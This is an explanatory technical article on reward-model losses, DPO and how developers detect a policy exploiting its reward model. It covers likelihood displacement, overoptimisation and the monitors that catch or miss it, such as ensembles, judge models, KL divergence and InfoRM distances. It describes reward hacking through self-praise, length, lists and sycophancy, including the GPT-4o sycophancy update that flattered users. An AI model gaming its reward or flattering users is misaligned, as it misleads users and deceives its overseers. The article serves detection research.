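None of these correlations applies directly to the Bradley-Terry loss. But the problems with the choice of test data also affect the loss, because it is computed from the same scores on the same pairs. Like high accuracy, a low loss on other models' answers may be weak evidence of how well the reward model scores the policy's own answers. A reward model that prefers the right answers for the wrong reason can have a low loss as well as high accuracy.

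Unlike accuracy, the loss depends on the size of the margins. In the example of the three answers about sleep, reward model F trains the policy faster than E and has a lower average loss over the three pairs (0.587 against 0.687), although E has the better accuracy. But the lower loss goes with faster training here only because the test pairs are the policy's own answers. If the validation set mostly compared good answers with answers in the wrong language, a reward model could have large margins and a very low loss on that set, yet give nearly equal scores to everything the policy writes.

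The loss also penalises poor calibration, which seems to predict little about the policy's quality. Wen and colleagues found that calibration error had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with best-of-n results and 0.06 with PPO results, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 for accuracy on the same answers. A fall in validation loss due only to better calibration is therefore weak evidence of a better policy, which is another reason to rescale the scores before comparing losses. A developer planning to use reinforcement learning could also measure accuracy and reward variance on a sample of the policy's own answers, which takes far less compute than a training run.

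## What does the loss show when it trains the policy directly?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the policy itself, so the loss changes as the policy changes. But the loss is computed only on a fixed set of comparisons, and a policy can get worse while its loss on them keeps falling.

### Deriving the loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the exponential formula for the best KL-penalised policy:

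π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers, so it is very expensive to compute. But it is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels in the margin. Writing y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, and leaving out the prompt,

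m = β ( log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] )

The loss is the average of −log σ(m), as before. The quantity β log(π/π₀) is the policy's implicit reward for an answer. It is positive if the policy makes the answer more likely than the reference policy does, and negative if it makes it less likely. Every policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward, so training needs no reinforcement learning stage.

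At the start of DPO training, the policy is a copy of the reference policy, so every probability ratio between them is 1, every margin is zero, and the loss is exactly ln 2 (about 0.693). DPO has no randomly initialized scoring layer to raise the starting loss. If a run starts well away from 0.693 with dropout off, the two policies probably differ, perhaps because someone loaded the wrong checkpoint.

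### Where the KL penalty goes

DPO comes from an objective with a KL penalty, but its logged loss has no separate penalty term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit in the reference policy. The code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes only the negative log-sigmoid of β times the difference in log-ratios.

β therefore sets the scale of the margin. To bring the loss on a pair down to 0.127, which takes a margin of 2, the two log-ratios must move 20 nats apart with β = 0.1 and 200 nats apart with β = 0.01. The same loss can correspond to a small change in one policy and a huge change in another, so loss curves from runs with different values of β are not comparable.

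Near the start, the curvature of the log-sigmoid does act like a KL penalty. Writing ρ for m/β, the loss is approximately

ln 2 − (β/2) × average of ρ + (β²/8) × average of ρ²

If both answers in each pair are independent samples from the reference policy, and the policy has moved only slightly, the average of ρ² is about four times the KL divergence. The loss is then about

ln 2 − (β/2) × (average of ρ − β · KL)

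which contains the same trade-off as the reinforcement learning objective. The loss can still fall below ln 2 for the same reason as with a quadratic penalty: the KL term is negligible for a small enough step.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this equivalence stops holding as training continues. The squared term has the same gradient as a KL penalty, up to a constant, only if the pairs come from the current policy. In ordinary DPO they come from an earlier policy, so the term restrains the current policy on answers in the dataset but not on the new answers it now generates.

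### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The loss depends on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both answers lose probability. Suppose β = 0.1 and training changes the log-probabilities as follows.

| Answer | Log-probability before | Log-probability after | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −50 | −60 | −10 | −1 |
| Rejected | −52 | −92 | −40 | −4 |

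The margin is −1 − (−4) = 3, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.049. The implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, yet the policy is now about 22,000 times less likely to write the preferred answer. The loss would be the same if the preferred answer had gained 10 nats and the rejected one had lost 20.

The loss can fall while the average log-probability of the preferred answers also falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The lost probability must go to other answers. The paper calls the displacement benign if those answers are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

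To rule out complicated causes, they trained small language models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

This happens because a language model scores each token by taking the dot product of the token's vector and the network's internal state. DPO pushes the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and the vectors are (1, 0) for "Yes", (−1, 0) for "No" and (−1.5, 1) for "Never". The direction is (0.5, −1). Adding this to the state changes the score of "Yes" by 0.5, "No" by −0.5 and "Never" by −1.75. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but only the score of "Yes" rises, because subtracting two similar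 vectors removes most of what they share.

The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models write pairs of answers to unsafe prompts and trained each model to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were already refusals. Training reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%, even though the only goal was to make the models refuse.

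They predict which pairs cause displacement by adding up the network's internal states over the tokens of each answer. If s⁺ and s⁻ are the sums for the preferred and rejected answers, the score is

s⁺ · s⁻ − ‖s⁺‖²

A higher score indicates more similar answers. When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs, the preferred answers' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores. In the safety experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals. It also raised refusal rates more than adding an ordinary language-modelling loss on the preferred answers did.

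A fall in the preferred answers' probability is not always harmful. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that developers often fine-tune the reference policy π₀ on the preferred answers first, so those answers are roughly samples from π₀. The average of log(π/π₀) over such samples is −KL(π₀ ‖ π), which is zero at the start of training, when π equals π₀, and negative for any other policy. The preferred answers' log-probability must therefore fall on average as the policy moves away from π₀. In their experiments, the policy improved at first as the preferred answers lost probability, and got worse only later.

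Later work confirms that the loss can fall mainly because the rejected answer becomes less likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that driving that answer's probability towards zero is enough to minimise the loss, whatever happens to the preferred answer. In *ACPO* (2026), which trains a model for images and text, ordinary DPO ended with implicit rewards of about +2 for preferred answers and −25 for rejected ones, so the rejected answers account for 93% of the margin. The preferred reward had fallen from an earlier peak but was still positive, which means the preferred answers remained more likely than at the start and were not displaced by Razin and colleagues' definition.

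Several methods change the loss to prevent the problem. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes one, Cal-DPO, which adds a squared penalty that pulls the implicit rewards towards ½ for the preferred answer and −½ for the rejected one. Both rewards are zero at the start of training, so the penalty is positive and the total loss starts above ln 2.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

DPO policies overoptimise in much the same way as policies trained against a separate reward model. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used seven values of β and three losses, which were DPO, IPO with (m − 1)², and SLiC with max(0, 1 − m). The IPO and SLiC losses start at 1, while the DPO loss starts at ln 2. In place of the gold reward, they used the win rate, which is the share of a policy's summaries that GPT-4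 preferred to those in the dataset.

As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell under all three losses. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, but a quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted them about equally well. The smallest model reached the highest divergences and began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimisation with IPO. With small values of β, most runs performed best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, so repeated training on the same comparisons cannot explain the decline.

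Answer length was part of the overoptimisation problem. Length explained more of the variation in log(π/π₀) in the smallest model than in the larger ones, and more when β kept the policy close to the reference. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features. But penalising length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so the policies must have been exploiting other features too.

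Neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the win rate. With DPO and SLiC, accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models had better accuracy and win rates, and it disappeared within each model size. The runs used different values of β, which change what a given loss means. This helps explain the result for the loss, but not the result for accuracy, which depends only on the sign of each margin.

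Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, avoid the problem with β by following a single run. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's public comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and GPT-4 judged its answers to 500 prompts. The win rate rose early in training, then declined while the training and test losses were still falling. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss would have missed a better policy from earlier in the run.

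This is evidence against treating overoptimisation in DPO as ordinary overfitting to the training comparisons, which is how *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes it. Ordinary overfitting would have raised the test loss, which Chen and colleagues saw only when they trained for longer.

They also found that lowering the loss often doesn't change which answer in a pair is more likely under the policy. The implicit reward measures change relative to the reference policy, so the rejected answer can have a lower implicit reward than the preferred one and still be more likely. If the reference policy gives the rejected answer a log-probability c nats higher than the preferred answer's, the trained policy ranks the pair correctly only when the pair's loss is below −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.313 for c = 10 and 0.049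 for c = 30. At the lowest validation loss, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly.

### Why a lower loss can go with a worse policy

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) proves that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher win rate or a smaller divergence from the reference policy. Suppose a policy can give three answers to a prompt: a good one with a gold reward of 1, a mediocre one with 0 and a bad one with −1. Annotators have compared only the good and mediocre answers, and they always prefer the good one. With β = 1, training might pass through the following stages.

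| Stage | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Loss | KL in nats | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Early | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.288 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Late | 30% | 3% | 67% | 0.095 | 0.65 | −0.37 |

The loss falls throughout because the good answer keeps becoming more likely relative to the mediocre one. The loss doesn't include the bad answer, so DPO would not change that answer's score if the policy could set each score separately. But a network uses the same parameters for all three answers, so training on the good and mediocre ones can also raise the bad one's score.

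A separate reward model can also overrate an answer that nobody compared, but the policy has to find that answer by generating text and having it scored. In DPO, the update that fits the comparisons can itself make such an answer more likely, and the policy generates no answers during training that could reveal this.

Zhang and Ranganath also prove that sampling fresh pairs from the current policy would not fully solve the problem, because the DPO loss would still not be a function of the win rate. They recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate. In their experiments with PPO, which trains on the policy's own answers, a lower training loss tended to go with a higher win rate. However, the same judge labelled the training data and measured the win rate, so the experiments could not reveal errors in the judge's preferences.

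The mix of comparisons also matters. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that if no policy the network can represent matches the true reward, DPO finds a compromise that weights each pair by its frequency in the data. The resulting policy can reverse some preferences or even have a lower average reward than the reference policy. Collecting more comparisons of one kind can therefore change the policy even if people's preferences stay the same.

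Nguyen and colleagues try to correct for the fixed dataset by multiplying the loss on each pair by a capped weight, [π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] × [π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)], so that pairs the current policy is unlikely to write get less weight. They tested the method on summarization with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and scored the summaries with a gold reward model. With β = 0.01, most of the other methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined, while the reweighted version kept improving or levelled off over two passes. On dialogue, GPT-4 preferred the reweighted version's answers to the dataset's preferred ones 74.0% of the time, against 71.1% for ordinary DPO.

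However, the reweighted loss is even harder to interpret. It also starts at ln 2, since every weight is 1 at first, but it can fall just because the weights shrink. In the earlier example, where the two answers lost 10 and 40 nats, the weight would be e⁻⁵⁰, and the pair would add almost nothing to the loss whether or not the policy ranked it correctly.

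## Which measurements show that a policy is exploiting the reward model?

The clearest sign of exploitation is that the proxy reward keeps rising while the quality of the same answers, judged independently, stalls or falls. Other signals are easier to measure or give earlier warning, but each can miss an exploit or raise a false alarm. All of these signals must be measured on answers from the current policy, because the comparisons used to train and validate the reward model may contain almost no examples of the exploit.

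### The gap between proxy reward and an independent judgement

A rising proxy reward does not by itself show whether a policy is exploiting the reward model. Coste and colleagues note that optimising against a fixed reward model almost always raises the score that model gives, and in Lai and colleagues' experiment the reward rose steadily even for the policy that collapsed. A developer also needs ratings of the policy's outputs from people or from a judge that did not supply the reward.

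The Bradley-Terry formula puts the reward model's scores and people's preferences on the same scale. If every new answer scores 2 points above the reference policy's answer to the same prompt, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the new answer 88% of the time. If they prefer it only 60% of the time, the real lead is about 0.4 points. Selection on random noise can also create a gap between the predicted and real leads, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the policy is getting worse. A fall in the independent judgement is much stronger evidence of that.

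The reward model's judgements and people's judgements must cover the same prompts. In an early Anthropic study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers compared snapshots of a policy from different points in training. The reward model clearly overestimated how much people would prefer the later snapshots. But its prediction was based on single answers added to existing conversations, whereas the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the models. When the researchers used the reward model to score the crowdworkers' own conversations, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared, which shows that this part came from the change of prompts and not from exploitation.

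In a newer experiment, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*) deliberately added a flaw to the reward so that they would know what the policy was exploiting. They used a language model as the judge instead of a Bradley-Terry reward model. The proxy reward was the judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with four such features on two datasets, and the policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs.

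The study defines the start of hacking as the first step at which both the average gap and the feature's share of high-scoring answers pass set thresholds. The start ranged from step 68 to step 478, and it came later for features that rarely accompanied good answers early in training. In this design, the average gap is half the share of answers that earn the bonus, so the start step shows when the policy adopted the feature. Judging whether quality suffered requires the clean score.

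An independent judge can also share the reward's bias. The table shows results for the models trained on instruction following. On Arena-Hard, a language model compares pairs of answers to general prompts.

| Model | Instruction-following benchmark | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Trained without a bonus | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |
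| Bonus for a fixed format | 27.3 | 7.0 |

The policy that learned to praise itself was the worst at following instructions but had the highest Arena-Hard score. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may reward some of the same habits that training did. The differences on Arena-Hard are small, but a developer who checked only that score would not have noticed the poor instruction following.

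A judge trained on the same comparisons as the reward model is especially likely to share its mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) evaluated policies with both a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those data. The PaLM 2 evaluation revealed more reward hacking.

### The loss on fresh comparisons

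The reward model is frozen during policy training, so its loss on a fixed validation set cannot change, but a developer can collect new comparisons as training proceeds. The current policy generates two answers to each prompt, annotators choose between them, and the developer computes the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on these choices.

A loss above ln 2, about 0.693, means that the reward model's probabilities are worse than predicting 50% for every pair. There are two possible reasons. To tell them apart, imagine multiplying every margin by a positive number c. When c is close to zero, the loss is approximately

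ln 2 − (c/2) × average margin

If the average margin is positive, multiplying the scores by a small enough positive c brings the loss below ln 2. The reward model then has useful information but is overconfident. If the average margin is zero or negative, no positive c brings the loss below ln 2, because the loss is a convex function of c. In that case, the scores on average favor the rejected response or neither response.

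A loss that rises towards ln 2 without crossing it is harder to interpret, because the policy's answers may simply have become closer in quality. Bai and colleagues tested one reward model on three sets of comparisons, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 70% to 67% as the answers got better. The model had been trained on all three kinds of answer, so the drop wasn't simply due to outdated training data. The researchers concluded that better answers are harder to tell apart.

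Agreement between annotators helps separate the two explanations. The example below uses invented numbers. Policies P and Q were trained against the same reward model. Within each row, all margins are the same size, and the noise floor is calculated on the assumption that all pairs are equally noisy.

| Source of the pairs | Size of margin | Ranking accuracy | Loss | Annotator agreement | Noise floor |
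|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original validation set | 1.5 | 80% | 0.50 | 75% | 0.42 |
| Policy P | 0.4 | 60% | 0.67 | 52% | 0.67 |
| Policy Q | 1.0 | 64% | 0.67 | 82% | 0.33 |
| Policy Q after more training | 2.0 | 45% | 1.23 | 82% | 0.33 |

The loss has risen to 0.67 for both policies. P's answers are so similar in quality that two annotators agree barely more often than chance, so no reward model could do better. Annotators usually agree about Q's answers, yet the reward model's loss is 0.35 above the floor, so its scores don't capture something that people can see. After more training, the average margin for Q is −0.2, so no rescaling would make the scores useful. Rescaling would help if accuracy in the last row were 60%. The loss would still be 0.93, but dividing the margins by five would lower it to 0.67.

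With 400 pairs, the standard error of Q's first loss is about 0.024. That is small enough to distinguish 0.67 from the floor of 0.33, but not from 0.693.

Instead of collecting repeated labels, the developer can train a new reward model on the original training data plus some of the fresh comparisons, then test both models on the remaining fresh pairs. If the old model has a loss of 0.67 and the new one 0.45, the old one was missing a preference that can be learned. If both have a loss of 0.67, the answers may be close in quality, or there may be too little new data. Gao and colleagues' reward models stayed near chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so training on the fresh pairs alone would be a poor test.

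Pairs from a single policy can't show whether the reward model overvalues a feature that all the policy's answers share. If Q puts bullet points in every answer, the bonus the reward model gives for them cancels out of the margin. The developer should therefore also compare Q's answers with the reference policy's. Suppose the reward model always scores Q's answer 1.5 points higher, but people prefer it only 40% of the time. The loss on these mixed pairs is 1.10, even if the loss on pairs of Q's own answers is at its floor.

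### Held-out preference models

Fresh labels are slow and expensive to collect, so Bai and colleagues also tried a test that doesn't need them. They split their comparisons in half and trained one reward model on each half, calling them the train and test preference models. They then optimised policies against the train model and scored the answers with both. The two scores agreed closely early in training but eventually diverged, with the test model giving the lower score. This happened at every size they tried, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, although larger preference models were more robust.

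This test can detect only the errors that the two models don't share. Suppose a train score is the sum of the gold reward, an error shared by both models and a private error, all independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances of 1, 0.15 and 0.10. An answer with a train score of 5 then has an expected gold reward of 4, a shared error of 0.6 and a private error of 0.4. The test model has the same shared error, so it scores the answer 4.6 on average. The train score is expected to be 1 point too high, but the expected gap between the two models is only 0.4. If both halves of the data come from the same annotators, a preference for confident answers common to those annotators would be part of the shared error. The researchers call these experiments inconclusive because the two models may fail in the same way.

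They also compared the policy's scores with the range of scores in the comparison data, which takes no extra training. One policy's helpfulness scores were within the usual range, but its harmlessness scores were far into the upper tail, and they considered it overoptimised for harmlessness. Many policies at that stage of the project gave exaggerated answers to any remotely sensitive question, such as telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. This check helps researchers choose which answers to read first, but a very high score can also be a real success.

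### Disagreement between reward models

An ensemble extends the comparison to several reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 from five random seeds and fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. Their accuracies on held-out data were nearly identical, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different answers more than half the time.

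The researchers tracked disagreement between reward models during reinforcement learning by sampling five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps and measuring how similarly the models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training continued, most sharply when the KL penalty was weak. It was lower between models with different pretraining seeds than between models that shared one. The researchers compared rankings because raw scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect the ranking. For ensembles that combine scores, they dealt with this constant by adding a score-centring penalty.

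Disagreement between reward models can rise without exploitation when the answers become nearly equal in quality, which can also raise the loss on fresh pairs. A more serious problem is that reward models can agree and all be wrong. In the helpfulness experiment, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the data were lists. After reinforcement learning, lists made up roughly 50% of answers for three of the five ensemble members and for the ensemble as a whole. Summaries doubled in length when an ensemble supplied the reward. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

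Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so their agreement would have looked reassuring. The researchers think ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but poorly far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Ensembles still reduced reward hacking, especially when their members had different pretraining seeds. But low disagreement between members is weak evidence that a policy is not exploiting the reward.

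### Signals inside the reward model

Some researchers look for exploitation in the reward model's internal states rather than its scores. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model called InfoRM that has to compress each answer into a small internal code. A penalty discourages the code from keeping information that doesn't help to predict preferences. The researchers then measure how far a new answer's code s lies from the codes of the reference policy's answers:

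D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Here μ is the average of the reference codes and Σ is their covariance matrix. D, the Mahalanobis distance, measures each shift relative to the usual variation in that direction. If a code has two uncorrelated numbers with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a shift of 0.5 in only the first number gives a distance of 0.5, while the same shift in only the second gives a distance of 5.

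If the reference codes are normally distributed, D² follows a known distribution, and the researchers flag any answer whose D² is so large that it would occur less than 1% of the time. When the code has two numbers, they flag answers at a distance above 3.03. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, their measure of severity, is the share of the policy's answers that are flagged. About 1% of ordinary reference answers would also be flagged, so only a share well above 1% is evidence of reward hacking.

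Across four language models and fifteen datasets, answers that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking were much further from the reference answers than other answers from the same policies. An earlier version of the work, *InfoRM* (2024), grouped the policy's answers into clusters and measured the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest reference answer. The resulting index rose sharply when outliers appeared.

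This work has three main weaknesses. GPT-4 looked for common patterns of reward hacking, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar exploits. The outliers appear in InfoRM's compressed codes but not in the internal states of standard reward models, so a developer can't simply add the test to an existing standard model. Outliers could also be good answers, for example if a policy found a much better way to explain something.

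*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes a way to detect exploits of a frozen reward model. One policy, the Hacker, searches for answers that the reward model overrates, while another network, the Auditor, learns to recognise them from the reward model's internal states. The Auditor then reduces the reward for suspicious answers during policy training. The detector will probably work best on exploits similar to those the Hacker found. *IR³* (2026) instead examines the trained policy, inferring which objective it has learned and estimating how much each feature of that objective contributes to hacking.

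### KL divergence, length and format

Developers usually log the KL divergence during training, but it measures how much the policy has changed, not whether the change is good. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy can exploit a feature such as a sycophantic tone while barely changing the total divergence.

The list format shows how little is needed. Suppose the reference policy writes lists in 8% of its answers, and training raises this to 50% without changing anything else. The divergence is

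0.5 × log(0.5/0.08) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.92) ≈ 0.61 nats

A divergence of 0.61 nats is about what the usual formula gives for best-of-4. A change that small would be easy to overlook in Bai and colleagues' training runs, where the divergence was typically below 100 nats.

Direct counts of length, lists or copied text show such a change much more clearly. The policy's counts should be compared with those for the preferred answers in the training data. In Eisenstein and colleagues' summarisation data, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, but the trained policy's summaries were far longer than either, well beyond what the annotators had preferred. Showing that the longer summaries were worse would still require judging their quality.

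Counts are also limited to features that someone has thought to count. Wang and colleagues propose a language-model agent that reads the prompts, answers and scores in a training log and looks for the point where hacking begins. The survey describes Evaluator Stress Tests, which make controlled changes to the policy's answers during training and measure the effect on the score. For example, if removing the bullet points from an answer about sleep lowers its score by 2 points without changing the advice, the reward model is rewarding the format.

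### Retraining on the policy's new answers

Labels on the policy's answers can help repair the reward model as well as test it. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on older answers and another on an even mixture of older and newer ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model. Both datasets were the same size, so the benefit did not come merely from more data.

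Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the cycle four times. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled pairs of answers. The researchers then fitted a new proxy reward model and trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round, but the gains diminished after about three rounds and some overoptimisation remained.

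Training each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar divergences for every method of combining the data. How safe a given KL divergence is therefore depends on the reward model, which is another reason not to treat KL divergence as a measure of exploitation.

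The experiment also shows that early detection matters, because a better reward model may not be able to correct a policy that is already overoptimised. When the researchers started each round from the previous round's policy, the policy did not recover from overoptimisation, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the original policy each round was the most reliable choice.

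Wolf and colleagues also measure the gap by rescaling the proxy and gold rewards to have the same mean and variance, then comparing their full distributions using maximum mean discrepancy. This measure is meant to detect differences among the highest scores, which matter most for optimisation. It rose again at high KL divergence in every round. But it doesn't show whether the same answers score highly on both rewards. If the gold rewards were symmetric around zero and each proxy reward were the gold reward with its sign flipped, the two distributions would match perfectly. The measure therefore supplements an answer-by-answer comparison of the rewards.

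### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The rollout finished on 25 April, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company missed the problem.

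The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably increased sycophancy further because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Before the launch, offline evaluations were generally positive, and users who tried the new version in small A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and none of the deployment evaluations tracked it. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later said that this was the wrong decision.

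The A/B tests were probably less independent of the reward than they looked, because their metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward. If users rate flattery highly, a flattering model will score well on both, just as two reward models trained on the same data can share a mistake. OpenAI reports no reward-model losses, so the case doesn't show whether they would have revealed the problem. Even a perfect prediction of users' ratings would not have shown that the ratings were a poor guide.

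OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, and then restored the previous version of the model. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try certain updates early and give direct feedback. In its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to refine its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy.

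### Matching the measurement to the question

| Measurement on the policy's answers | Question it can answer | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward against human judgement | Do people like the answers as much as the reward model predicts? | People may share the bias, or the prompts may differ |
| Proxy reward against a separate judge model | Does the improvement convince a judge that did not supply the reward? | The judge may like the same features |
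| Loss on fresh pairs from one policy | Can the reward model still rank this policy's answers? | A feature that every answer shares cancels out |
| Loss on pairs of new and reference answers | Does the reward model predict whether people prefer the new policy? | It may be high only because the scores are overconfident |
| Annotator agreement or a retrained reward model | Is the loss high because the answers are close in quality? | Few labels or too little new data |
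| Held-out preference model | Is the policy exploiting errors specific to one reward model? | Both models may have the same error |
| Ensemble disagreement | Are the reward models uncertain about these answers? | They may all be wrong together |
| Distance in InfoRM's internal codes | Are the answers unusual in ways related to preference? | Unusual answers may be good, and standard reward models lack the pattern |
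| KL divergence | How far has the policy moved? | Exploits can be small changes, and large changes can be improvements |
| Length and format counts | Which visible habits has training amplified? | Someone must choose what to count |
| Scores after controlled edits | Is the reward model paying for a particular feature? | The edit may also change the quality |
| Expert testing | Is there a problem that nobody thought to measure? | Impressions are hard to quantify and easy to overrule |
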